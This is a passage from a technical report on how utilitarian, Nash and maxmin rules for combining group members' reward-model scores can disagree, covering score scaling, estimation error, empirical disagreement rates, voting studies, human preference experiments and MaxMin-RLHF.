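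## Can the scale or the accuracy of the scores create or hide a difference?

Every example so far has used the members' scores as given. But a reward model's scores have no natural zero or unit, and they are only estimates. Changing the scale, or errors in the scores, can make two rules disagree or bring them into agreement even when people's opinions of the texts stay the same.

### What each rule has to compare

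In the opening pool, with scores of (9, 9, 1) for A, (7, 6, 3) for B and (4, 4, 4) for C, the utilitarian rule picks A, the Nash rule picks B and maxmin picks C. If we multiply member 3's scores by three, the pool becomes (9, 9, 3), (7, 6, 9) and (4, 4, 12), and all three rules pick B. If we instead add three points to each of member 3's original scores, the utilitarian and Nash rules pick A and maxmin picks B.

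| Rule | Change that never affects its pick | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Adding a separate constant to each member's scores | A common unit for gains and losses |
| Nash | Multiplying each member's scores by a separate positive number | A zero for each member |
| Maxmin | Applying one increasing transformation to everybody's scores | Comparable score levels |

Adding a constant to one member's scores raises every candidate's total by the same amount, so the highest total stays the highest. Multiplying one member's scores by a positive number changes every product by the same factor, so the highest product also stays the highest. Applying the same increasing transformation to every member's scores keeps them all in the same order, which preserves the highest minimum.

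The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind of comparison a unit comparison (how much one person gains relative to another's loss) and the last a level comparison (who is better off). *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) proves a converse result for the product. Suppose all scores are positive and a ranking of options is continuous, places one option above another whenever everybody prefers it, and stays the same when each member's scores are multiplied by a separate positive number. The ranking must then follow a product of the scores, each raised to some power. Treating members alike makes the powers equal, which gives the Nash rule.

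Settings of α between the three rules require more information from the scores than the rules themselves do. When α is between 0 and 1, the rule sums scores raised to a power between 0 and 1. According to the encyclopedia, this requires both a common unit and a fixed zero.

### One choice, two names

Moore and colleagues note that the Nash rule is the utilitarian rule applied to the logarithms of the scores. We therefore can't learn much from a rule's name until we know the scale of the scores.

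Blair and Larson score texts on two scales, the probabilities described earlier and their logarithms. In their energy example, the best statement had probabilities of 0.56 and 0.63. Multiplying them gives 0.353, and adding their logarithms gives −1.04, which is the logarithm of 0.353. A team that added log-probabilities and called its rule utilitarian would therefore always pick the same text as a team that multiplied probabilities and called its rule Nash. Maxmin would pick the same text on either scale.

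Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a different path from the mean to the minimum. With k for the degree of inequality aversion (they write α for −k), their formula is

−(1/k) log[ (e^(−k·u₁) + … + e^(−k·uₙ)) / n ].

It approaches the mean as k falls to 0 and the lowest score as k grows. It works with negative scores, and adding the same constant to everyone's scores never changes the pick. Using it on scores u gives the same picks as using the earlier α family on e^u, with α = 1 + k, so the utilitarian rule for u is the Nash rule for e^u.

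### Raw scores and probabilities

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of someone preferring text X to text Y is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)).

A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring X, and a gap of four points to 98%. We can therefore convert a raw score into the probability that a member prefers the text to a reference text.

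Suppose a reward model gives A scores of (4, −1) and B scores of (1, 1). The utilitarian rule picks A, because the raw sum is 3 for A and 2 for B, but maxmin picks B. If the reference text scores 0 for both members, the probabilities are (0.98, 0.27) for A and (0.73, 0.73) for B, and B has the higher sum, product and minimum. When the group moves from B to A, member 1 gains three points and member 2 loses two on the raw scale, but on the probability scale member 1 gains 0.25 and member 2 loses 0.46.

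The choice of reference text matters too. In this table, each cell gives A's value and then B's.

| Reference text's score | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 / **1.46** | 0.26 / **0.53** | 0.27 / **0.73** |
| 2 | **0.93** / 0.54 | 0.042 / **0.072** | 0.05 / **0.27** |
| 4 | **0.51** / 0.09 | **0.0033** / 0.0022 | 0.007 / **0.047** |

All three rules agree when the reference scores 0. When it scores 2, the utilitarian rule differs from the other two, and when it scores 4, maxmin does. Neither member's preference between A and B changes. Any figure for how often the rules disagree on real data likewise applies to one particular scale.

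### What pairwise training leaves open

A reward model trained on pairs of texts learns only about differences between scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) explains that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the training objective unchanged but affects the result of any non-linear transformation of the scores. Two later guides, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), repeat the point about constants, and the second adds that a single score needs a separate calibration step before it can be used as a probability.

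Each group member's scores may have a different constant added to them. Bakker and colleagues trained their reward model on pairs of statements that the same member had rated for the same question, so no pair shows whether one member is more satisfied than another.

Separate constants don't affect the utilitarian rule's pick. They affect maxmin the most, because they can change who counts as worst off. Adding 5 to member 2's scores in the last example gives (4, 4) for A and (1, 6) for B, and maxmin switches from B to A. Both versions of the scores fit the pairwise data equally well. In practice, one network produces all the scores, so members with similar opinions probably get similar constants. But nothing in the training pairs requires this for members with opposite opinions, and the rules are most likely to disagree in groups with such members. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly calls comparing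 a poem's score with a program's "not grounded" if people only ever compare poems with poems and code with code.

Bakker and colleagues had ratings from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), but lost the information about levels when they converted the ratings into pairs. A pair rated 7 and 5 then looks the same as a pair rated 3 and 1, although the participant who gave the 3 and 1 disagrees with both statements. A model trained to predict the ratings would keep that difference. Comparing its scores across people would still depend on them meaning the same thing by "agree", and the researchers say they assumed comparable preferences "for simplicity".

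The unit of the scores is also uncertain, which is a problem for the sum. A wide gap between two scores means that a member chooses consistently, which may be because they feel strongly or because they read carefully. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models people who differ in consistency and finds that, without further assumptions, the data cannot separate a person's consistency from the size of the reward difference. If one member's choices imply gaps twice as wide as another's, that member has twice the influence on the total.

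Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, argue that the smallest difference a person can notice is a meaningful unit for comparing utilities between people. By analogy, a gap in scores that makes someone choose one text over another 73% of the time would count the same for everyone. The drawback is that a member who cares a great deal but clicks carelessly counts for less.

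### Where to put the zero

The Nash rule fails on negative scores. A text with scores of (−3, −3) has a product of 9 and would beat a text with scores of (2, 2), which has a product of 4. Weymark and Tsui found that adjusting the formula doesn't avoid the problem, because if scores can be positive or negative, the only rankings that meet their conditions are dictatorships, which follow one member's scores and ignore everyone else's.

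The simplest remedy is to add a constant c to every score. Text A has raw scores of (4, −1) and text B has (1, 1), so their products become (4 + c)(c − 1) and (1 + c)². B wins when c is between 1 and 5, and A wins when c is above 5. As c grows, a one-point gain in either score raises the product by nearly the same proportion, so the Nash rule becomes more like the utilitarian rule. In any finite pool, a large enough constant makes the Nash rule pick a text with the highest total. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, add a constant of this kind to keep every score positive. They point out that it cancels from every comparison in the training data, but that different values may lead to different choices.

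Sometimes the zero has a practical meaning. In one of Moore and colleagues' scenarios, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of two others, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first proposal has the higher sum, but the second has the higher product. If every group already had a $50 discount and we counted the total discount, the scores would be (51, 151, 151) and (101, 101, 101), and the first proposal would have the higher product as well. Nash set the zero at "no deal", and a group that asks an AI for a joint statement would have to decide what "no deal" means.

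Another option is to subtract each member's lowest score in the pool, which removes any constants left by training. Park and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues considered a version of this. The zero then depends on the worst texts, so a text that nobody would choose can change whether A or B is chosen. If the pool of A and B also contains a text with scores of (−2, −2), the products are 6 for A and 9 for B. If that text's scores are (−9, −9) instead, the products are 104 for A and 100 for B, and the choice switches from B to A.

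We could also divide by each member's range, so that everyone's scores run from 0 to 1. Constants and multipliers then have no effect under any of the three rules. But a member who barely distinguishes the texts now has as much influence as one who loves some and hates others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about fairness, since this kind of scaling treats a modest person with cheap food as equal in welfare to someone who is satisfied only with caviar. Scaling can also erase the difference between two texts. If the pool contains only A and B, the scores become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the texts tie under all three rules.

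### The ends of a seven-point scale

A scale with a top score hides how much people like their favourites. If we cap the scores in the opening pool at 7, A's scores fall from (9, 9, 1) to (7, 7, 1), and their total falls from 19 to 15. B's total is still 16, so the utilitarian rule switches to B, in agreement with the Nash rule. A floor hides how strongly people object, which can make a divisive text look more acceptable than it is.

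Even the numbering of the labels can change which output the Nash rule selects. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of (7, 1) have a higher product than (3, 2), by 7 to 6. If we number the same labels from 0 to 6, the products become 0 and 2, which reverses the ranking. This renumbering doesn't change how outputs rank by sum, but using the sum assumes that the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" is worth as much as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Maxmin needs only the order of the labels, provided everyone uses them in the same way.

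### Bending the scale on purpose

Some developers transform scores deliberately. In two studies, developers do this for a model that must be both helpful and harmless, using one reward model for each aim. Combining scores from the two reward models uses the same arithmetic as combining scores from two people.

Wang and colleagues convert each score into the probability of beating a reference response, take the logarithm and add the results. If the two judgments are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on both counts, so this method applies the Nash rule to probabilities. In their example, one response beats the references with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another with 0.45 and 0.99. The two responses have equal sums of raw scores, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. On the raw scale, going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3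 points, as much as going from 50% to 91%.

The reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of 64 sampled responses. According to a separate evaluator model, training on the transformed scores produced better models than training on the raw sum. This was true however strongly training kept the model close to its starting point.

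*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a threshold for an acceptable score. The best version doubled the penalty for harmlessness scores below zero, applied a logarithm to those above zero, and left helpfulness scores unchanged. Excluding ties, a judge model rated the resulting model's outputs better than those of a model trained on a plain sum in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The threshold again depends on where zero falls, which pairwise training does not determine. The researchers chose the threshold by testing a few values. That is a reasonable way to tune one model, but it doesn't make different people's scores comparable.

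### What scoring errors do to each rule

Suppose the scale is right but each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. In a group of five, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error in the mean to 1/√5, or 0.45 points. If all five members are equally satisfied, the lowest prediction is on average 1.16 points below their true satisfaction, because taking the minimum tends to select the most negative error. Its standard deviation is 0.67 points.

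This can make maxmin worse than the utilitarian rule for the worst-off member, whom maxmin is meant to help. If one text is worth 5 to every member and another is worth 4, the first is better under both rules. With these errors, the utilitarian rule picks the first text 94% of the time and maxmin picks it only 86% of the time, so the worst-off member does better on average under the utilitarian rule.

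The downward error is also larger when several members' scores are close to the minimum than when one member's score is far below the rest. For example, a text worth 4 to all five members has a higher minimum than a text worth 3 to one member and 7 to the other four, but its predicted minimum averages 2.84, against about 3 for the second text. Maxmin therefore picks the second text about 55% of the time, even though the rule is meant to find even-handed texts like the first. It still does better here than the utilitarian rule, which almost always picks the second text because its total is much higher.

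Which effect is larger depends on how accurate the predictions are. In the random model from the previous section, with two candidates and independent normal scores, maxmin helps the worst-off member more than the utilitarian rule does only if the correlation between predicted and true scores is above roughly 0.5. The threshold is about the same for groups of two and five. Real reward models may be above or below this threshold, which may be one reason Bakker and colleagues found a reversed result in one of their comparisons.

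The Nash rule is most sensitive to errors in low scores because it multiplies the members' scores together. Predicting 1.5 instead of 1 for one member raises a text's product by 50%, while predicting 6.5 instead of 6 raises it by 8%. A large enough error can also make a predicted score negative.

Some errors are correlated. If a reward model overrates a fluent text by one point for everybody, the mean and the minimum are both one point too high, and a larger group doesn't reduce the error. If it underrates one member's satisfaction with every text by the same amount, the sum still selects the same text, but maxmin may favor that member at the expense of someone who is actually worse off.

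Zhong and colleagues handle uncertainty pessimistically, judging each option by the least favourable scores consistent with the data before applying the Nash, utilitarian or maxmin rule. A prediction of 5 that could be off by 2 counts as 3, so it loses to a prediction of 4 that could be off by 0.5, which counts as 3.5. They prove a bound on the resulting loss of welfare that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from each party, so four times as much data halves the bound. However, more comparisons of this kind don't determine the constant, and the guarantee holds only for the constant they chose.

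Another correction is to estimate each text's lowest true score from all five predictions and their usual errors, instead of taking the lowest prediction, and then pick the text with the highest estimate. In the random model, when the predictions are very noisy, this nearly always selects the text with the highest predicted total.

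## How often do the rules disagree on real preference data?

Moore and colleagues published the most direct count of disagreements between the utilitarian and Nash rules. They applied both rules to two sets of problems they generated and to three existing datasets. Their count does not include maxmin.

| Data | Disagreements | Cases | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, scores of 1, 51 or 101 | 162 | 19,657 | 0.82% |
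| Generated, scores from 1 to 101 | 172,144 | 999,901 | 17% |
| Value Kaleidoscope | 1,521 | 98,694 | 15% |
| NLPositionality | 3 | 291 | 1.0% |
| Moral Machine | 89 | 12,600 | 0.7% |

The percentage in the Value Kaleidoscope row doesn't match its counts. The counts give 1.5% (1,521 of 98,694), so either the percentage or one of the counts is wrong by a factor of ten. The other four rates match their counts. If 1.5% is correct, all three existing datasets have rates of 1.5% or less, and the only high figure comes from randomly generated scores.

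### Why one generated set has twenty times the rate of the other

In both generated sets, three groups of equal size choose among three proposals. If every score must be 1, 51 or 101, there are only 27 possible proposals, few enough to compare by hand. The sum and the product rank two proposals in opposite orders only when one proposal gives 1 to one group and 101 to each of the other two, and the other proposal gives 51 to every group. The first has the higher sum and the second has the higher product, as with the medical discounts in the previous section, which have these same scores.

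The rules pick different winners only if a pool contains both of these proposals and the third doesn't prevent the disagreement. If the third is (51, 51, 101), for instance, it ties for the highest sum and has the highest product. In a full count, the winners differ in 324 of 19,683 pools (1.6%), exactly twice the published number. Moore and colleagues removed duplicates, but that took out only 26 pools, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. On this count, the gap between the two generated sets is about tenfold. Maxmin agrees with the Nash rule in all 324 pools.

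Coarse scores also produce ties because the sum can take only seven values. In another 1,944 pools (9.9%), the proposals that tie for the highest sum have different products. For example, (1, 51, 101) and (51, 51, 51) both add up to 153. The disagreement rate stays at 1.6% if we count these ties as agreement, but rises to 6.7% if the utilitarian rule breaks them at random.

When scores can be any whole number from 1 to 101, exact ties are rare and the rules can disagree on many more pairs of proposals. For example, scores of (5, 90, 80) have a higher sum than (40, 60, 55), at 175 versus 155, but a lower product, at 36,000 versus 132,000.

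Moore and colleagues call their figures "ballparks" because the number of disagreements depends heavily on the form of the scores. For example, counting the extra $50 discount from the previous section would remove all 324 disagreements in their coarse set.

### Turning dilemmas and surveys into scores

The three existing datasets did not come as scores for a pool of candidates, so Moore and colleagues had to define the groups, candidates and scores. They also gave the groups different weights. The utilitarian rule multiplies each group's score by the group's weight, and the Nash rule raises the score to the power of that weight.

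Value Kaleidoscope includes a model that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a moral dilemma. For each one, the model estimates its relevance and the probability that it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Moore and colleagues treated each value as a group, its relevance as the weight, and "support", "oppose" and "either" as the candidates. The scores in their example run from 1 to 2, which amounts to adding 1 to each probability.

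In that example, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name, hoping to help the couple reconcile. Six values, including friendship, mostly support the idea, with scores of 1.6 to 1.9. Five values, including honesty, oppose it completely, with scores of 2. The weighted sum is slightly higher for opposing (14.77 against 14.58), but the weighted product is higher for supporting (25.0 against 23.3). These figures use a support score of 1.9 for compassion, which corrects an error in the published table. Without the added 1, all three products would be zero, because each verdict has a probability of zero under at least one value.

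NLPositionality collected judgments from people in different demographic groups on whether everyday behaviour is acceptable. The candidates are five answers, from "It's very bad" to "It's very good", and a group's score for an answer is the share of its members who gave it. For "children doing risky things", 30% of respondents aged 10–20 answered "It's bad" and 15% answered "It's okay". Among those aged 20–30, the shares were 43% and 57%. Moore and colleagues report that the utilitarian rule picks "okay" and the Nash rule picks "bad". With the weights they print, both rules pick "bad", and the rules disagree as reported only if the two age groups' weights are swapped. The overall disagreement rate is also uncertain. If the 291 cases were independent, three disagreements would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 3%.

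The Moral Machine experiment gathered millions of responses about whom a self-driving car should save. Here the groups are countries, compared five at a time and weighted by population. The candidates are principles such as saving more lives or saving humans over pets, and the scores measure how strongly people in each country favour each principle. In the published example, the utilitarian rule is reported to choose saving more lives and the Nash rule to choose saving humans over pets, but both rules choose humans over pets when applied to the rounded scores in print.

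None of these datasets closely resembles a group choosing one text. In Value Kaleidoscope, a model supplies the scores, and the "members" are abstract values. The other two use shares or averages for whole populations, so they don't show when one person strongly dislikes an option. One such low score often makes the Nash and utilitarian rules choose differently, so the rates of around 1% may be too low for small groups. Moore and colleagues stress that even a small rate adds up to many decisions when automated systems make them. In their experiments, people mostly preferred the Nash pick when the two rules differed.

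### Voting rules usually elect the same candidate

Researchers have far more data on elections, though for different rules. Plurality elects the candidate with the most first-place votes. The Borda count gives candidates points based on their rank on each ballot. Condorcet methods elect the candidate who would beat every rival in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. Social choice theorists have produced many examples in which these methods disagree.

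A 2007 analysis, *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, applied all three methods to four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates and a large number of voters. The methods largely agreed, contrary to what two centuries of thought experiments and simulations had suggested.

Larger collections of elections show similar results. In 2024–25, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy studied about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, around half of them political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. It found that Condorcet methods and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate, agreed in the overwhelming majority of them. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, assembled 7,582 "elections" from sources such as tennis rankings and music charts,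 where a voter might be one week's ranking. After reducing each election to 15 candidates and 30 voters, they also found that rules often chose the same winner, although some datasets differed.

*An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, by Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, compares voting rules on more than 25 million elections built from Netflix ratings. Each election had three or four films as candidates and at least 350 voters. The study measured how closely each rule's full ranking matched that of Copeland's rule, a Condorcet method. Agreement was about 98% for Borda and a repeated form of instant runoff. For plurality, it was 92% with three films and 87% with four. These percentages appear to be rank correlations, so they don't give the share of elections with the same winner. The data may overstate agreement, because the study counted only people who gave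 every film in the set a different rating as voters.

### The exceptions

Plurality is usually the rule that disagrees with the others. Mattei and colleagues note that it also stood out in earlier studies of professional associations and unions. It counts only first choices, so similar candidates can split their supporters' votes. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations*, a 2025 paper on American ranked-choice elections, cites a comparison by McCune and McCune (2024) in which plurality and a version of the Borda count agreed less often than any other pair of methods, but still chose the same winner about 76% of the time.

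The other exception in the Netflix data, the veto rule, matters more for maxmin. This rule elects the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last. Armstrong and Mattei associate it with the lowest score, and the Borda count with the sum of scores. The link between the veto rule and the lowest score is loose, because no rule that adds up points from each voter can represent the minimum exactly. Mattei and colleagues tested a rule that gives a point to each voter's top two films, which is the veto rule when there are three films. When there was a Condorcet winner, this rule picked it about 88% of the time, the lowest rate in the study, against about 95% for plurality, Borda and the runoff rule.

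The same pattern appears when voters elect a committee. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, simulated elections with 50 voters and up to seven candidates, mostly using artificial preferences. For a committee of k seats, each voter approved of their k favourite candidates. If a voter's score is the number of winners they approve of, three of the rules in the study correspond to the rules in this report:

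- Bloc voting maximises the total score, so it is the utilitarian rule.
- Proportional approval voting counts a voter's first approved winner as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. The total grows roughly like a logarithm, which makes it similar to the Nash rule.
- Minimax approval voting maximises the lowest score, so it is maxmin.

The researchers measured the difference between committees on a scale where 0 means identical and a randomly chosen committee scores 0.71 against any rule. Bloc voting and proportional approval voting differed by only 0.07 on average. Minimax approval differed from both by 0.60, almost as much as a random committee.

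Part of that distance comes from ties. With one seat and 50 voters, every candidate has a lowest score of 0 unless all voters share a favourite, so a fixed tie-breaking order decides the winner. Ties also help explain why two versions of the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which tries to give as many voters as possible at least one winner they approve of, differed by 0.67. Minimax approval and these two versions performed worst by Caiata and colleagues' standards when every voter ranked one half of the candidates above the other half.

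Rules for electing committees can agree more often in other settings. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) compared five rules that use ranked ballots. Each pair of rules chose the same committee in a majority of elections, except for the pair made up of a rule that counts only first choices and a rule that fills seats through successive ranked-choice contests. When the committees differed, it was often by a single candidate.

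### What elections can tell us about choosing a text

Voting rules can all choose one text while rules based on the sum, product or minimum of the scores choose another. Suppose three members give text X scores of (5, 5, 1) and text Y scores of (4, 4, 6). Two members prefer X, so plurality, Borda and Condorcet methods all choose it, but Y has the higher sum, product and minimum. The results differ because rankings leave out how strongly each member prefers a text, and here two members prefer X by one point while the third prefers Y by five.

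The size of the electorate matters too. With hundreds of voters, one person can rarely change the result under Borda or a Condorcet method, but in a group of five, one member supplies a fifth of the weight in the utilitarian sum and may alone determine the minimum that maxmin uses. In the random model from earlier, maxmin and the utilitarian rule disagreed more often as the group grew. If we applied maxmin to the original Netflix ratings, where at least 350 people rated each film from 1 to 5, every film would probably have at least one rating of 1, so all the films would tie.

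The election studies therefore make it more plausible that the utilitarian and Nash rules often agree on real preferences, as the low disagreement rates in Moore and colleagues' datasets also suggest. The election studies give much less reason to expect either rule to agree with maxmin.

### Nobody has published the count for AI outputs

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often the utilitarian, Nash and maxmin rules pick different texts from pools of language-model outputs. The 90% agreement in *GT-HarmBench* concerns the outcomes of two-player games. Blair and Larson scored generated statements by how well they satisfied the least satisfied group member, but they compared ways of writing statements, not how often different rules would choose different ones. Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules on AI-written statements, using simulated preferences for a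 range of personas. They found that plurality and the Schulze method, the Condorcet method used in the Habermas Machine, can select statements that do poorly as common ground. They judged this by the proportional veto standard described earlier, which doesn't use the sum, product or minimum.

The preference data that developers usually collect can't show how often the rules disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if each person compares only one pair of responses, a population that is indifferent between them looks the same as one split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents. Both produce a 50–50 result. An egalitarian rule might treat the two populations very differently, so counting disagreements requires data on how strongly people feel.

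The closest study uses numerical ratings of options instead of texts. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) asked three language models to recommend one of five options to two people. Half the cases used random ratings, and half used ratings of films that both people had seen. In one case, option C had ratings of (1, 9) and option D had (4, 4), so the sum favoured C, while the minimum and the product favoured D. Du fixed the share of such conflicts at 60% in advance, so that figure doesn't measure how common they are.

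All three models in the study applied both rules perfectly when told which to use. Without that instruction, they still recommended a single option in 93–98% of the conflicts, but they differed in which rule their choices matched. On the film ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest sum 56% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 27% and Qwen 3.6 Plus 61%. Otherwise they chose the option with the highest minimum. In a separate test on the random ratings, repeating the same prompt changed the choice in 8–20% of conflicts, depending on the model.

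## When the rules disagree, who gains and what do people prefer?

The main result of the choice experiments by Moore and colleagues is that when three groups have to share one proposal, most people pick the one with the highest product of scores over the one with the highest sum. However, a simple preference for equality would explain most of these answers.

### Choosing the "best compromise"

Moore and colleagues recruited US adults on the online platform Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal affected three groups of equal size, and participants chose the proposal that was the "best compromise". A group's score for a proposal stood for days cut from the wait for an appointment, minutes cut from the journey, years of life gained or dollars off the cost of a visit. In the main experiment every score was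 1, 51 or 101, as in the coarser of the two generated sets described earlier.

The researchers chose 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product pick different proposals. They put each scenario in all four contexts and collected three answers per version, for 216 answers in each of four conditions. Some participants saw only text. Others also saw a bar chart in which a proposal's total area matches its sum, a chart of three-dimensional boxes whose volumes match the products, or both charts.

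| Charts shown | Chose the product's pick | Chose the sum's pick | Chose the third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 |
| Area | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both | 158 | 24 | 34 |

Without charts, 54% of answers went to the product's pick and 17% to the sum's. With the area chart, 76% went to the product's pick and 12% to the sum's, even though the sum's pick covers the most area. A bar chart also makes it obvious when one group gets almost nothing, since a bar of height 1 nearly disappears beside one of height 101.

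People seem to have found the text alone hard to follow. Without charts, they chose the third proposal, which neither rule picks, more often than the sum's pick. Moore and colleagues also included 11 control scenarios in which the sum and the product agree. In these, 56 of 132 answers (42%) matched the shared pick without charts, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With charts, 64–76% matched. The results with charts are therefore the better guide to what people wanted, provided the charts didn't change their preferences.

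A bigger problem is that, in this coarse set, the sum and the product disagree only over scores of (1, 101, 101) and (51, 51, 51). The sum picks the first and the product picks the second, which gives one group 50 more points, gives each of the others 50 fewer, and lowers the total by about a quarter. Maxmin also picks the second, as would anyone who just wants every group to get the same amount. So the 165 answers are good evidence that people reject the sum in these cases, but much weaker evidence that they favour the product in particular.

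Moore and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They compared the product with a rule that takes the sum and subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups. Whatever the size of the penalty, participants preferred the product's pick when the two rules differed. They also report a strong preference for the product over the minimum. This preference must come from ties or from scenarios with finer scores, because the product and the minimum never strictly disagree in the coarse set. There, any proposal with a lowest score of 51 has a product of at least 132,651, while any with a lowest score of 1 has a product of at most 10,201. A preregistered repeat without charts, using scores anywhere from 1 to 101, again found that people favoured the product over the sum.

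Earlier experiments also count against maxmin. Moore and colleagues cite work by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, whose participants preferred a higher total to the best possible outcome for the worst-off. If people dislike the extreme cases of both the sum and maxmin, a rule between the two will appeal to them. The product is one of many such rules.

The wording of the question may have influenced people's answers. "Compromise" suggests that each side gives something up, and 51 is halfway between 1 and 101. People might have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good, but the researchers didn't vary the wording. The result also had no effect on anyone in the experiment. Moore and colleagues warn that a sample from one country may not represent people elsewhere.

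### Finding a restaurant for five people

Researchers who build group recommender systems, which suggest a film, trip or restaurant to several people at once, have compared the same rules for about two decades. Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci (2023), in *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles*, call them additive, multiplicative and least misery. They had data on 79 real groups, with 282 people in total, that had each chosen a travel destination together. A model trained on past choices predicted a group's choice better than any of the fixed rules they tried, so real groups don't seem to follow one formula. However, what a group chooses may differ from what would please it most.

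Researchers usually measure how people judge a group recommendation by describing a made-up group to outsiders. In a study by Barile and colleagues, 288 people made 1,152 such assessments. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) used those assessments to build a new system and then ran a study of the same design with 284 people. Each participant saw five fictitious friends' ratings of ten restaurants, on a scale from 1 to 5. The participant then saw a recommendation and rated, from −3 to 3, whether it was fair to all the friends, whether the friends would be satisfied with it and whether they would agree on it.

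There were four types of group: uniform groups, whose members had similar tastes; divergent groups, whose members all had different tastes; minority groups, in which one member differed from the rest; and coalitional groups, which split into two camps. Each participant judged one group of each type and saw recommendations from the same strategy every time.

| Strategy | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
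|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery (maxmin) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Members choose in turn | 0.61 | **0.70** | 0.74 |
| Strategy picked by a language model | **0.82** | 0.68 | **0.81** |

For the last row, Waterschoot and colleagues trained a language model on the older assessments to predict how people would judge a recommendation. The system ran six strategies for each group and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. It came first on fairness and consensus, but the strategy of taking turns narrowly beat it on satisfaction. The three strategies missing from the table (approval voting, majority voting and following the single highest rating) did worse on every measure.

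The sum and least misery are never more than 0.10 apart. With about 40 people per strategy and answers that typically vary by more than a point and a half, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The study did not test a multiplicative strategy, so it provides no evidence of how the Nash rule would have done.

Averaged over all the groups, the strategies differed reliably only on consensus. But on all three measures, the effect of the strategy depended strongly on the type of group. Waterschoot and colleagues report differences within only two types, coalitional and minority groups. In coalitional groups, participants rated the model's picks as fairer than the sum's and more likely to win agreement. In minority groups, they rated the model's picks higher than majority voting's on satisfaction and consensus.

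This result can't be attributed to any single rule, because the model selected a different strategy for each of the study's four coalitional groups: the sum, taking turns, least misery and majority voting. With only four groups, one unusual case could also affect the result.

Two features of the design probably made differences between the rules harder to see. In the scenario, the group had already visited each strategy's top three restaurants, so participants judged its fourth choice. Rules with different favourites can easily share a fourth choice. Also, no participant saw two strategies' recommendations for the same group, whereas the experiments by Moore and colleagues showed the competing picks side by side.

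### Training a model for the worst-off group

So far the rule has only chosen among finished options. Developers can also use it to decide what a model learns to write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a language model so that its outputs get high scores from a reward model. Usually there is one reward model for everybody. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave each group its own and trained the language model π to maximise

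min over groups u of F_u(π), minus β × D(π).

Here F_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the outputs of the language model π, and D(π) measures how far π has moved from the starting model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and updates π to raise that score.

This requires knowing who belongs to which group. The method starts with two reward models, assigns each person to the one that better predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the tests, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. However, it needs several comparisons from each person, because one doesn't provide enough information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a result showing that asking people to pick the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, could in principle supply nearly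 all the missing information.

Chakraborty and colleagues built the conflict into their tests. In the smaller one, GPT-2 wrote film reviews. Four fifths of the preference data came from a simulated group that wanted positive reviews, and one fifth from a group that wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced long, positive reviews. The maxmin version produced fairly short, positive ones, which was possible because a review can be both.

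The larger test used Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging for the second group in each pair, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Pair | Single reward, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | Single reward, equal numbers | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | **60.0%** |
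| 2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | **56.0%** |
| 3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | **55.6%** |

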